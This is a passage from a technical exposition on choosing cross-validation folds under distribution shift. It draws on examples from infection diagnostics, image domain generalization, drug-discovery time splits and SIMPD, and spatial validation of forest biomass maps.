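Leave-one-study-out also distorts the estimates in these data, making them too pessimistic for weak models. When a held-out study has only one diagnosis, that diagnosis becomes rarer in the training data. Bacterial samples make up 57% of the dataset but only 45% of the training data when the British sepsis study is held out. A model that learned only these frequencies would give the British patients a lower probability of bacterial infection than it gave patients in the viral studies, so its AUC over all the studies would be below 0.5.

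### Patients at Stanford

Mayhew and colleagues then used leave-one-study-out and the six averages to choose a final classifier with data from all 18 studies. The best scores were 0.76 for logistic regression, 0.77 for boosted trees, 0.85 for support vector machines and 0.87 for neural networks. The winning network had linear activations, so it was mathematically no more flexible than logistic regression. The 0.11 gap between the two therefore came from the team's choice of training settings.

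Without changing the network further, they applied it to patients in Stanford's intensive care unit, whose blood they measured on a different kind of instrument. Three physicians reviewed each patient's record, and the main analysis used the 109 patients whose diagnosis the physicians agreed on. The table gives the AUCs, with 95% intervals for the Stanford patients.

| Diagnosis against the other two | Leave-one-study-out | Stanford, all 109 | Stanford, 70 enrolled within 36 hours of admission |
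|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial | 0.92 | 0.86 (0.77–0.93) | 0.92 (0.83–0.99) |
| Viral | 0.92 | 0.85 (0.76–0.93) | 0.91 (0.82–0.98) |
| Not infected | 0.78 | 0.82 (0.70–0.91) | 0.86 (0.72–0.96) |

The patients enrolled early are the fairer comparison, since the training studies had taken blood within 24 hours of the first suspicion of infection. Patients enrolled later had often been on antibiotics for longer, and a few with confirmed bacterial infections had low bacterial scores. Mayhew and colleagues concluded from the close match in the early group that the classifier had overfitted little or not at all. But the intervals are wide enough that the error estimate could have been somewhat optimistic, and Stanford is only one hospital. The result supports using leave-one-study-out to estimate error. Because the team tested only one classifier there, though, we can't tell whether the one that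 random folds would have chosen would have done worse.

A later version of the test did less well on bacterial infections in a different population. *Host Response Classifiers Identify Infection and Illness Severity and Improve Antibiotic Decision-Making* reports AUCs of 0.82 for bacterial and 0.89 for viral infections among 346 patients in emergency departments at seven sites. Procalcitonin, a standard blood marker for bacterial infection, had an AUC of 0.76.

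### Should the same folds choose the settings?

Researchers disagree about whether an analyst who estimates the error on whole studies should choose the settings that way too.

The argument for holding out whole groups is that some settings let a model exploit the peculiarities of the groups it has seen, and only held-out groups reveal this. In the example with four schools, random folds strongly favored a model that had no advantage at a new school. The same problem occurs in the blood data, which are real.

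Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing Fault Detection Against Domain Shifts Using Stratification-Aware Cross-Validation*, found a similar benefit for machinery. They trained models to detect faults in cooling equipment, air-handling units and a power network, including kinds of fault missing from the training data. They set aside one kind of fault as a test and held out each remaining kind in turn to choose the settings. Models chosen this way missed fewer of the unseen faults than models chosen with random folds or a single random validation set. However, Tan and colleagues showed only the cases in which the standard methods had done badly, and left out those in which nearly all models caught the unseen fault. This probably makes the average benefit look larger than it was.

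One argument against holding out whole studies is that they provide few independent comparisons. Suppose that setting A beats setting B by 1 percentage point on average across all future studies, but that the gap varies between studies with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, an analyst who compares the settings on four held-out studies will pick the worse one about 25% of the time. With 18 studies this falls to about 8%. The cancellation that Wager described removes the effect of a study being hard for both settings, but not this variation in the gap between them. Random folds measure the gap far more precisely, but only in familiar studies, meaning those that also appear in the training data. They lead to the right choice whenever the setting that does better in familiar studies also does better in new ones.

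A follow-up from Inflammatix shows what can happen when there are few comparisons. In *Optimization of Genomic Classifiers for Clinical Deployment*, Mayhew, Tran and colleagues (2020) used the same 29 genes to predict which patients would die within 30 days. They divided 33 studies, with 3,288 patients in total, into five folds and chose the settings with the highest AUC. They then tested the chosen models on 348 patients from four new studies. The results for support vector machines were as follows.

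| Settings tried | AUC in cross-validation | AUC in the new studies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.758 | 0.736 |
| 100 | 0.800 | 0.782 |
| 250 | 0.801 | 0.749 |
| 1,000 | 0.839 | 0.708 |

Trying more settings kept raising the cross-validation score, but after the first hundred the chosen model did worse on the new studies. Keeping each study in a single fold evidently doesn't prevent overfitting to the held-out studies. Only 175 of the training patients had died, and more than half of the 33 studies recorded no deaths, so there was much less information for choosing between settings than one would expect from the number of patients. Some of the decline may be chance, since the new studies had only 80 deaths and each AUC there has a standard error of about 0.03. With boosted trees, both scores barely changed as the number of settings rose from 50 to 25,000.

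The other argument against shifted validation data is that they create a second shift. Suárez-Barro, Vidal Aguiar and Lama Penín (2026), in *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery*, compared about 20 models that predict from a molecule's structure whether it is toxic. Two of their test set designs make the test molecules structurally unlike the training molecules. For these designs, they picked the validation molecules at random from the remaining data. They argued that a validation set of dissimilar molecules could add a further shift between training and validation data and bias the selection.

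This objection is strongest when the validation set also determines when training stops, as it did in the toxicity benchmark. The model then never trains on the validation molecules, so if a whole family is held out, the model learns nothing from that family. An analyst can avoid that loss by retraining on all the data after choosing the settings, although the settings may still suit a model trained on fewer groups. But the objection doesn't address the problem in the blood data, where validation samples that closely resembled the training samples led to models that failed on new studies.

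### Evidence from image benchmarks

Researchers in domain generalization have compared the two approaches on a larger scale. They study how to train models that work on new groups, which they call "domains". For example, a model trained on photographs and cartoons may have to work on sketches.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, released a benchmark called DomainBed with seven image datasets, nine training methods and three ways to choose settings. The first way, pooled validation, holds out a random part of each training domain. The second is leave-one-domain-out. The third, which they called an oracle, chooses settings on data from the test domain, which developers usually can't do. They tried 20 random settings for each method and test domain. The table shows the average accuracy of ordinary training, which just minimizes the error over the pooled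 data.

| How settings were chosen | All seven datasets | Without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 70.7% |

Pooled validation beat leave-one-domain-out on average for all nine training methods. For ordinary training, most of the gap came from Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset of tinted digits in which the relation between color and label changes from one domain to the next. There, leave-one-domain-out gave 34.2% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing, while pooled validation gave 52.0%. Colored MNIST has only two training domains, so each round of leave-one-domain-out trains on just one. Over the other six datasets, the gap was 0.8 points.

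Few researchers repeated the comparison in the following years. The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) reported that most work in the field chose models by pooled validation. *OoD-Bench* (2021) avoided leave-one-domain-out because it multiplies the number of training runs and leaves too little training data when there are few domains. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (2022) also noted that recent methods rarely used it because it required many experiments. That paper lists accuracies under both approaches for six methods on DomainNet, a large image dataset, and accuracy was lower under leave-one-domain-out for every method.

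*How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) argued that pooled validation can favor models that rely on spurious features, meaning cues that predict the label in the training domains but not elsewhere. *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (2024) considered developers who have only one domain, and found that validating on artificially altered images led to a better choice among six methods than validating on unaltered ones. This creates a shift without taking a domain out of the training data, but the developer has to guess which alterations resemble the real shift.

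The most careful recent test is *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026). Zaveri used two image datasets to develop a rule for choosing settings, then fixed the rule before testing it on two others. From 64 candidate settings, the rule kept the 16 best by pooled validation, then chose the one with the best leave-one-domain-out score, which was the average accuracy over held-out domains minus the standard deviation between them. Across 14 new domains, the rule's choice was on average 0.097 percentage points more accurate than the choice by pooled validation alone (95% interval −0.685 to 0.960), but it was better in only five domains and worse in nine. The rule's choice had the better leave-one-domain-out score in all 14 cases, so better scores on held-out domains did not reliably lead to better results on new ones.

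Because the rule began with pooled validation, testing it gives little evidence about leave-one-domain-out used alone. Zaveri could compare the two methods on the eight domains used to develop the rule, where the accuracy of all 64 settings was known. On average, the setting with the best average leave-one-domain-out score fell 2.1 points short of the best available setting, and the pooled choice fell 0.9 points short. Zaveri suggested three possible reasons why leave-one-domain-out did worse. The held-out domains may differ from each other in other ways than the new domain differs from them, the models inside leave-one-domain-out train on one domain fewer, and scores on single domains are noisy.

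### When holding out groups helps selection

The image and blood datasets differ in how closely the domain is related to the label, which may be why their results seem to conflict. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that in their datasets, apart from Colored MNIST, the domain changes how the images look but probably carries no information about how images relate to labels. A model therefore gains little by recognizing the domain, and settings that work well on familiar domains mostly work well on new ones. In Zaveri's two development datasets, the rank correlation between the pooled validation score and accuracy on the new domain averaged 0.81 and 0.94. In the blood data, a model that recognized the study could often infer the diagnosis, and the ranking under random folds was a poor guide to performance on unseen studies.

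The domains in Colored MNIST matter a great deal to the labels, but there are too few of them to justify leave-one-group-out for selection. Holding out groups while choosing settings is therefore most likely to help when there are many groups and they are informative about the outcome, as with the 18 infection studies. With three or four groups that carry little information about the outcome, random folds are probably safer for choosing settings, and the analyst can still hold out whole groups to estimate the chosen model's error.

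One compromise is to use held-out groups only to choose between settings that random folds rate almost equally. In Zaveri's test, the held-out-group rule won five times and lost three when its chosen setting ranked second to eighth in pooled validation, and lost all six times when the setting ranked lower. Zaveri noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs a test on new data.

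## Drug discovery projects: imitating the order in which compounds are made

In the earlier cases, the folds were whole studies, sources or image collections. In a drug discovery project, the natural grouping is by date. Chemists make some compounds, test them, and use the results to decide what to make next, so a model trained on the compounds made so far has to predict the properties of compounds designed later.

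A project usually starts with a protein involved in a disease and a few compounds that act on it weakly. Chemists make variants of these compounds, often over several years, and measure the potency of each in an assay (a standardized laboratory test). A compound is more potent if less of it is needed to produce the same effect. A model that predicts potency from chemical structure would let the team skip variants that are unlikely to work.

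### Why later compounds differ from earlier ones

Landrum, Beckers and colleagues (2023), in *SIMPD*, call the link between early and late compounds "continuity of design". As a team learns more about its target, its compounds generally become more potent, although it may give up a little potency to improve other properties. In 138 projects at the drug company Novartis, the share of active compounds was typically 11 percentage points higher among the last 20% of compounds than among the first 80%. The compounds' structures change too, so both the inputs and the outcome shift.

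Random folds don't preserve the order in which compounds were made. A late compound in the validation fold usually has close relatives in the training data, including some that the team made in the same month. The model can then interpolate between variants that would not exist yet at the time of a real prediction.

Landrum and colleagues consider random splits more acceptable for service assays, which measure general properties such as solubility for many projects at once, because they found no strong trends over time in such data. Kearnes, Goldman and Pande (2016), in *Modeling Industrial ADMET Data with Multitask Networks*, give some reason to doubt that random splits are acceptable here. They used 22 datasets of this general kind from Vertex Pharmaceuticals, with about 280,000 measurements of solubility, metabolism and similar properties. Test compounds were much more likely to have a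 very similar training compound under random folds than under a time split, which trains on earlier observations and validates on later ones.

The choice between the two also affected which model scored higher. Under the time split, logistic regression had a median AUC of 0.758 and random forests 0.719, but random forests did better under random folds. However, the random folds left more data for training, and the difference under the time split was not statistically significant.

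### Sheridan's comparison at Merck

Sheridan (2013), a chemist at the drug company Merck, tested which way of choosing the held-out compounds best estimates accuracy on new ones. Random selection overestimated it. A version of leave-class-out selection, which makes the held-out compounds structurally unlike the training compounds, underestimated it. A time split gave the estimate closest to the accuracy of real prospective predictions, and Sheridan recommended it as a standard check alongside random selection.

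Leaving out whole classes of compounds is probably too strict, because most later compounds are variants of earlier ones. Validation should be harder than predicting a near copy but easier than predicting a new class.

Merck kept using time splits. In *Light Gradient Boosting Machine as a Regression Method for Quantitative Structure-Activity Relationships*, Sheridan, Liaw and Tudor (2021) trained models on the first 75% of the molecules in each of 30 company datasets and tested them on the rest. They measured accuracy as the squared correlation between predicted and measured values. Unlike the R-squared in the drug release study, this measure cannot fall below zero, and it does not penalize predictions that are all too low by the same amount. A model trained on early, weaker compounds could easily make that mistake, which matters if chemists rely on the predicted values but not if they only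 want a ranking.

A time split also gives only one test set. Suárez-Barro and colleagues could repeat the random splits in their toxicity benchmark five times, but not the time split. Suppose a project has 1,000 compounds and the test set is the last 200, of which 120 are active. If the model's true AUC on such compounds is 0.75, the measured AUC has a standard error of about 0.03 when the 200 compounds are independent. The error is larger when compounds come in families of close relatives, because they carry less information.

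*Analyzing Learned Molecular Representations for Property Prediction* (2019) cites this noise as a reason to use splits based on chemical structure, which an analyst can repeat with different random seeds. But as in the example with four schools, repeating a split that estimates the wrong quantity does not correct it.

### Scaffold and cluster splits

The more common reason for not using a time split is that public datasets seldom record when compounds were made or tested. ChEMBL, a large public database of drug-like molecules, gives publication dates for many measurements, but Landrum and colleagues point out that the publications often come from unrelated groups, so the later compounds do not build on the earlier ones.

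Researchers therefore usually split public data by structure. A scaffold split strips the side groups from each molecule and keeps molecules with the same remaining core in the same fold. A cluster split keeps groups of molecules with similar fingerprints in the same fold. A molecule's fingerprint is a list of the small substructures it contains. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of substructures they share divided by the number that at least one of them has, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

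Scaffold splits are less strict than they sound, because changing one atom in a ring creates a new scaffold. Practical Cheminformatics' *Some Thoughts on Splitting Chemical Datasets* (2024) shows two molecules that differ in this way and have a similarity of 0.66. If one is in the training data, predicting the other is easy. The same article compares four splits on a dataset of solubility measurements, with these results for a boosted-tree model:

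| Split | R-squared, compared with random folds |
|---|---|
| Scaffold | 0.04 lower |
| Butina (clusters of similar fingerprints) | 0.05 lower |
| UMAP (clusters on a two-dimensional map of the fingerprints) | 0.11 lower |

The scaffold split was not clearly different from random folds or the Butina split, and the UMAP split was the hardest. The article still favors Butina splits, because a two-dimensional map loses much of the information about similarity and because the seven UMAP clusters differed greatly in size, which adds noise.

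Pedro Ballester's research group, which proposed the UMAP split, disagrees. In a reply under the article, the group cites its tests on 60 datasets of cancer drug responses, where the best method's hit rate (the share of selected compounds that proved highly potent) was 46% under the Butina split and 12% under the UMAP split. The hit rate was lower still in unpublished laboratory tests on two other cancer cell lines. If that holds up, even the UMAP split, the hardest of the four, was optimistic for that use.

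This seems to contradict Sheridan, who found that splits with dissimilar test compounds were too pessimistic. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) reports both findings. They can both be right, because the disagreement over the best split is largely about how the model will be used. Ballester's group wants to search large collections for new kinds of active molecule, most of which will look unlike anything in the training data. Sheridan was estimating accuracy on the compounds that a company would make next.

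Researchers also disagree about how to tell whether a split is hard. Ballester's group judged this by how badly models do on the split. Reimer, Do and Green (2026), in *Chemical space separation*, object that by this standard no model could ever generalize well, since good performance would show that the split was easy. They prefer to measure the average similarity between all pairs of training and test molecules. On this measure, scaffold and UMAP splits were not consistently harder than random splits in three of eight public datasets.

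They also found that this average predicted model performance better than the type of split did. However, it is poor at detecting near copies. Suppose a test molecule has a similarity of 0.9 to one of 1,000 training molecules and 0.1 to the others. Its average similarity is 0.1008, almost the same as the 0.1 it would be without the near copy, even though that copy may be all a model needs to predict the test molecule well. *SIMPD* uses the nearest molecule instead.

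### Simulating a time split

Landrum and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and Novartis, asked whether they could learn what a time split looks like from projects with dates and then reproduce it in data without dates. SIMPD stands for simulated medicinal chemistry project data.

They began with 138 datasets from finished Novartis projects, containing 157,885 compounds. The smallest dataset had 335 compounds and the largest 6,585, and the projects had run for 5.7 years on average. They called a compound active if its potency passed a fixed threshold, and split each project by date, with the earliest 80% of its compounds in the training set.

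Next they calculated 418 properties of every compound and looked for those that changed in the same direction over time in most projects. From the most consistent, they picked four by hand that were easy to interpret and not strongly correlated with each other. Later compounds tended to be harder to synthesize, larger and more polar, and to have fewer benzene rings for their size.

They also compared how close the late compounds were to each other and to the early ones, using two functions of a distance t:

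- G(t) is the fraction of late compounds that have another late compound within distance t.
- F′(t) is the fraction of late compounds that have an early compound within distance t.

Distance runs from 0 to 1. Landrum and colleagues added up each function over 100 steps between those limits. The sums have a simple interpretation, because adding up a cumulative distribution in this way gives approximately

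$$\sum G \approx 100\,(1-\bar d_{late}), \qquad \sum F' \approx 100\,(1-\bar d_{early}),$$

where $\bar d_{late}$ is the average distance from a late compound to the nearest other late compound, and $\bar d_{early}$ is the average distance to the nearest early one. If the sums are 75 and 55, for example, the nearest late compound is 0.25 away on average and the nearest early compound 0.45 away.

In a random split, ΣF′ is larger than ΣG because four fifths of the compounds are in the training set, so a test compound's nearest relative is usually there. In the actual time splits, ΣG was larger because late compounds formed their own families, some distance from the early ones.

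Landrum and colleagues also tried a neighbor split, which puts the compounds with the fewest close relatives in the test set. This also made ΣG larger than ΣF′, but both sums tended to be lower than in the time splits. Neighbor splits test a model on isolated compounds, whereas compounds made late in a real project have relatives, though many of those relatives were also made late.

These observations became eight objectives for an artificial split. The first four are differences between the test set's median and the training set's median.

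| Objective | Target | Share of projects that shifted this way |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of synthesis (score) | +0.28 | 88% |
| Number of atoms other than hydrogen | +3.1 | 75% |
| Polar surface area | +13.2 | 76% |
| Benzene rings per 1,000 such atoms | −8.8 | 81% |
| Share of actives in the training set | as in the project's time split | |
| Share of actives in the test set | as in the project's time split | |
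| ΣG − ΣF′ | between 10 and 30 | |
| ΣG | above 70 | |

The last two targets mean that the nearest early compound should be, on average, 0.1 to 0.3 farther away than the nearest late one, which should itself be less than 0.3 away. Mapmakers choose folds on a similar principle, by matching the distances to the nearest training point.

No formula gives a split that meets all eight targets, so SIMPD searches for one with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by recombining and altering them:

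1. Group the compounds into clusters, and create 500 candidate splits by putting randomly chosen clusters in the test set until it holds 20% of the compounds.
2. Measure how far each candidate is from each objective.
3. Combine candidates with each other and alter some by exchanging a tenth of the test compounds for training compounds. Every test set must stay at 20% of the data and remain somewhat clustered.
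4. Keep the better candidates and repeat for 300 generations.
5. Choose one split from the survivors.

The last step needs a rule, because the survivors are splits that no other candidate beats on every objective at once. Landrum and colleagues gave each split i the score

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{8} w_j\, e^{-x_{ij}},$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the scaled distance of split i from objective j, and kept the split with the highest score. The weight $w_j$ is 10 for ΣG − ΣF′, 5 for ΣG and 1 for each of the others. The two similarity objectives therefore account for 15 of the 21 available points. This reflects the hypothesis that similarity within the test set, and between test and training sets, is essential to what sets time splits apart.

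### How well SIMPD imitates a time split

Landrum and colleagues trained random forests on the Novartis projects under all four kinds of split and compared the AUCs. Random splits usually gave higher AUCs than the time split, and neighbor splits tended to give lower ones. SIMPD's AUCs were generally closer to those of the time split, but they were still too high, and their errors resembled those of random splits more than those of neighbor splits.

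In some projects, contrary to the usual pattern, even the neighbor split gave a higher AUC than the time split, including some where the model worked reasonably well. Structurally isolating the test compounds therefore does not guarantee a pessimistic estimate, which suggests that something besides similarity makes late compounds hard to predict.

A much simpler method, averaging the results of the random and neighbor splits, gave estimates that tended to be closer to the time split than either alone. Landrum and colleagues did not pursue it because it is ad hoc and has no statistical justification. The objection is fair, since nothing ensures that the two errors will cancel in another dataset. But the average needs no target values and no genetic algorithm, so it is the natural baseline for SIMPD. The main comparisons in *SIMPD* are with the two separate splits, not their average.

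The test of SIMPD was also not independent, because the target values came from the same 138 projects on which Landrum and colleagues then checked the method. For example, the median training compound had 31 atoms other than hydrogen, and the median increase was 9%, which gives 2.8 atoms, close to the target of 3.1. Two more targets, the shares of actives, came from each project's own time split, which a user without dates does not have.

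It is hard to say how much this matters. Six of the targets were the same for every project, and fitting a handful of constants to 138 projects leaves little room for overfitting. Knowing the shares of actives should also help less with AUC than with accuracy, because AUC does not change when only the frequency of actives in the test set changes. Still, Landrum and colleagues could have removed most of the doubt by taking the targets from some projects and testing on others, as in leave-one-group-out. Even that would show only that the method works for Novartis. Chemists at another company might start from different compounds or follow different design rules, so their late compounds might shift in other ways.

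Landrum and colleagues then applied SIMPD to 99 datasets from ChEMBL, where they replaced the two targets for actives with the typical Novartis increase of 11 points. The AUCs were generally lower than under random splits, as intended, but without the real project order, nobody can check whether they were low enough. *Finding the most potent compounds using active learning on molecular pairs* uses these datasets as simulated time splits to test a method for choosing which compound to measure next. Because the result of SIMPD's search depends on its random starting point, Landrum and colleagues suggest that users may want to generate several splits for each dataset.

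### Later knowledge in the training data

A time split divides the compounds at a cutoff date, but the model may still have access to information from after that date.

Morita, Mizuno and Kusuhara (2022), in *Investigation of a Data Split Strategy Involving the Time Axis*, found a clear case in the prediction of side effects. They split 451 marketed drugs at October 1998, training on the 361 that came to market first and testing on the other 90. For comparison, they drew 20 random splits of the same size. They predicted eight kinds of side effect, using nine sources of information about each drug and six learning methods.

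Random splits gave higher AUCs than the time split for six of the eight side effects. The largest gap was for liver and bile disorders, with a median difference of 0.072. But one source of information, a record of which proteins each drug interacts with, extracted automatically from published articles, did better for liver disorders under the time split than under random splits with all six methods.

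Morita and colleagues suspected that the articles were published after the drugs were found to cause harm. When a drug turns out to damage the liver, researchers study why and publish its interactions with proteins involved in liver injury. Consistent with this, articles about the 15 most predictive proteins had tended to appear sooner after approval than articles about other proteins for the later drugs. A model for a drug that is not yet on the market would have no such articles. After Morita and colleagues removed the inputs that might contain later knowledge, the best AUC under the time split was about 0.68.

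Their study is also relevant to SIMPD. By several measures the early and late drugs covered similar regions of chemical space, yet the late ones were harder to predict. A split designed to match distances would have missed much of this difference. The late drugs were probably harder to predict partly because some belonged to new groups. For example, the models failed on both rapamycin and the closely related temsirolimus, which were in the test set. A random split would often have put one of them in the training data.

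Kearnes and colleagues looked for a similar problem in neural networks trained on several assays at once. If each assay has its own cut-off date, the network may be trained on one assay's 2014 results and tested on another assay's 2012 compounds. They retrained the networks with the same dates for all assays. The median AUC differences between the two versions were about 0.01 or less, and none was statistically significant. Kearnes and colleagues warned, however, that other collections of assays could give different results.

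### Close relatives across the cut-off

Another objection, raised by Wallach and Heifets (2017) in *Most Ligand-Based Classification Benchmarks Reward Memorization Rather than Generalization*, is that many compounds made after the cut-off are nearly identical to compounds made before it, so a model can score well by looking up the most similar known compound.

They measured this with AVE bias, the amount by which active validation molecules are closer to active training molecules than to inactive ones, plus the corresponding amount for inactive molecules. When AVE bias is high, copying the label of the nearest training molecule usually gives the right answer. They approximated a time split for 42 proteins by training on one release of ChEMBL and testing on what the next release added. The correlation between AVE bias and the AUC of random forests was 0.84, and it was also high in benchmarks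 that used scaffold splits.

Any sound model should do better on molecules similar to those it has seen, so the correlation does not prove that the models only memorized. Close relatives of training molecules belong in the validation set if chemists will use the model on the next small variation of a known compound.

Wallach and Heifets argue more convincingly that a prediction helps a project only if it changes what the chemists do. Chemists can often guess how a near copy of a known compound will behave, so a model that is right only about near copies adds little, however high its average accuracy. A practical response would be to report the error separately for compounds near to and far from the training data, and let the team decide which error matters to it.

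### Reactions: a series of cut-off years

Much of the noise and arbitrariness of a time split comes from using a single date. Bradshaw, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging reaction prediction models to generalize to novel chemistry*, split at many dates. They predicted the products of chemical reactions from their ingredients, using data from patents that went back to the 1970s.

They first compared three ways to split the data without regard to time. The model's first guess was correct for 65% of reactions under a random split, 58% when they kept each document's reactions together, and 55% when they kept each author's reactions together. A patent often lists many versions of the same reaction, so a random split puts near copies in both the training and test data.

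Then they set aside test reactions for every year and trained a series of models, each on reactions up to a different year. All the models had the same number of training reactions, so that the amount of data would not affect the comparison. Accuracy was highest near the end of a model's training period and fell steadily after it. The model trained on data up to 1996 still predicted some reactions correctly almost 25 years later, because many common reactions stayed common.

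This gives an analyst something that a single time split cannot, which is an estimate of how quickly a model goes out of date. Someone who retrains every year needs the error one year after the cut-off, while someone who plans to use a model for a decade needs the error over ten years. (Another way to deal with aging data is to give recent observations more weight.)

Part of the decline came from reactions that did not exist earlier. Chemists first reported the Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, which attaches nitrogen to an aromatic ring, in 1994. The model trained on data up to 1996 had one example in its training set and correctly predicted 5.2% of a separate set of these reactions. Models with later cut-off years had many more examples and correctly predicted over 60%.

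Bradshaw and colleagues also tested this kind of novelty by holding out whole types of reaction. For each type, they trained a second model with 1,000 examples of that type, which separates types that are hard to predict from types that are merely unfamiliar. For the Heck reaction, accuracy was 63% with the examples and 7% without them. Leaving out one subtype of the Suzuki reaction reduced accuracy by less than 10%, but other Suzuki reactions were still in the training data, much as a second arm of the same trial was in the lung cancer study. When they removed those too, accuracy fell much further.

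Holding out a reaction type can let a model train on later discoveries. If chemists discovered types A, B and C in that order, a model tested on B may have learned from C, which may have been developed from B. Time splits avoid this but mix the arrival of new reactions with changes in the ingredients chemists use. Bradshaw and colleagues concluded that no single split is best and recommended using several together.

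### Models that change which compounds get made

Even a perfect time split tests a model on compounds that chemists chose without it. Kearnes (2020), in *Pursuing a Prospective Perspective*, argues that this makes time splits different from true prospective validation, although chemists often treat the two as equivalent. Once a team uses the model, it will make some compounds that it would otherwise have skipped and skip others that it would have made. The past test set no longer represents the future. In the notation of the first section, the distribution of deployment tasks now depends on the model f:

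$$R_{deploy}(f) = E_{T \sim P_{deploy}(f)}[L(T,f)].$$

The change can be large even if the model is exactly as good as the time split indicated. Suppose a model's predictions have a squared correlation of 0.36 with measured potency on past compounds, and that predictions and measurements both follow a normal distribution. The chemists then design many candidates similar to the past compounds and make only the 20% with the highest predictions. The predictions vary much less among the compounds they make, and the squared correlation falls to about 0.11. Yet these compounds are on average 0.84 standard deviations more potent than if the team had picked at random, and the typical error of a single prediction is unchanged. A team that compared 0.11 with 0.36 might wrongly conclude that the model had failed.

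The opposite mistake is also possible. A model may give high scores to a kind of molecule that chemists have always avoided, perhaps because it is unstable or costly to make. The old data contain no such molecules, so no split of those data can show whether the high scores are wrong. A bank has the same problem if it knows about repayment only from the people it lent to. Wallach and Heifets note that chemists have made only a small and biased part of all possible molecules and tend to stay close to their current best ones.

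As a remedy, Kearnes proposes letting the model choose compounds, then making them and measuring the results. This experiment tests the whole process, including how chemists respond to the predictions, so a fair comparison runs the old and new processes from the same starting point. One comparison may not be enough, because different chemists choose different compounds and each chemist's preferences change over time. Replacing some of the chemists' choices with fixed rules would make the experiment easier to repeat, but it would ignore judgment that is hard to write as a rule. Kearnes accepts that teams can't afford this for every model, and sees time splits as a sensible check before spending money on laboratory work.

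## Forest biomass maps: holding out whole regions

To map something like soil acidity or air pollution, researchers measure it at some places, train a model to predict it from satellite images and climate records, and use the model to fill in the rest of the map. They disagree about which cross-validation folds correctly estimate the error of such a map. Much of the argument has been about forest biomass, the mass of living trees above the ground, which scientists use to estimate how much carbon forests store.

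### Spatial dependence

Two patches of forest a kilometre apart usually have similar soil, rainfall and species, so they hold similar amounts of biomass. Statisticians call this spatial dependence, or spatial autocorrelation. They measure it with the variogram, which is half the average squared difference between the values at two places a distance h apart:

$$\gamma(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\big[(Z(s) - Z(s+h))^2\big],$$

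where Z(s) is the biomass at place s. The variogram is low at short distances and usually rises until it levels off at a distance called the range. Places farther apart than the range are no more alike than any two places in the region.

The formula also gives the error of a very crude map, made by predicting the biomass at each place with the value measured h kilometres away. The expected squared error is 2γ(h), which is small when h is small, even if the mapmaker knows nothing about why some forests hold more biomass than others.

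Under random folds, most held-out places have close neighbours in the training data, so a model can do well by predicting values similar to those nearby. It can do this without coordinates, because rainfall, temperature and elevation also vary smoothly across space, and their values at a place indicate roughly where it is. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, give the example of a lizard that spread gradually through a group of islands. Even if climate had no effect on the lizard, it would improve a model's predictions, because nearby islands have both similar climates and similar lizard populations.

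The usual check for this problem, looking for spatial patterns in the model's errors, can miss it. A model that has used climate as a stand-in for location has already fitted much of the spatial pattern, so its errors may show none.

### Biomass in central Africa

Two widely used maps of tropical forest biomass came from models with good validation scores, yet they showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (2020), Ploton, Mortier and colleagues suspected that the scores were too good because the validation did not account for spatial dependence.

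They had inventories from 113 logging concessions in five countries, covering 11.8 million trees. They averaged the plots within one-kilometre squares and dropped squares with few plots, sparse forest or recent disturbance, leaving 28,225 squares. Biomass was spatially correlated up to about 120 km. They trained a random forest on 36 input variables. Nine came from MODIS, a satellite instrument that records reflected light, and the others described climate, terrain and soil.

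They scored the model with random 10-fold cross-validation and with 44 spatial folds. Each spatial fold was a cluster of squares spanning at most 150 km. R-squared here is the squared correlation between predicted and measured values, as in the Merck study.

| Method | R-squared | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) | Error as share of average biomass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10-fold | 0.53 | 56.5 | 19% |
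| 44 spatial folds | 0.14 | 77.5 | 26% |
| Always predicting the training average | | 82 | 28% |

In regions held out as a whole, the satellite and climate data reduced the error by only 4.5 tonnes compared with a constant guess.

Ploton and colleagues also measured how the score changed with distance. They held out one square at a time, removed all training squares within a given radius of it, and repeated this for 1,000 squares and 16 radii from 0 to 150 km. R-squared was 0.50 with no squares removed, about 0.15 at 50 km, and close to zero beyond 100 km.

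Two further tests support the explanation that the model was mostly using location. A random forest given only the coordinates of each square did about as well as the full model at every radius. Predicting the coordinates from the 36 inputs gave a typical error of only about 25 km. The inputs could therefore be used to identify a square's location, much as gene activity could be used to identify the study in the infection data.

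The result may be partly specific to these inputs. MODIS measurements stop responding to additional biomass at about 100 tonnes per hectare, and the forests in the study averaged 296. Ploton and colleagues accept that better use of the satellite data might improve the predictions. They claim only that the two published maps are probably no better than interpolating between the measurements, not that the maps are wrong. The problem also occurs outside forests. For a global map of soil nematodes (tiny worms) with a reported R-squared of 0.86, a model that used only coordinates reached 0.80.

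### Blocks and buffers

Spatial folds come in two main forms. With blocks, the analyst holds out whole contiguous areas, like the 44 clusters. With buffers, the analyst holds out a single point and removes all training data from a zone around it.

Blocks take less computation than buffers because one model can predict a whole fold. Ploton and colleagues needed 16,000 model runs for their buffers. But a point at the edge of a held-out block may be right next to the training data. This is probably why the 44 clusters, although up to 150 km across, gave about the same R-squared as a 50 km buffer.

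Roberts and colleagues found the same difference in a simulation. They created 100 artificial landscapes of 50 by 50 cells, in which the abundance of a species depended on four spatially dependent environmental variables. They then fitted random forests, whose errors were spatially dependent up to a distance of about 10 cells. A buffer of that radius gave a good estimate of the error, but blocks had to be substantially wider to do the same.

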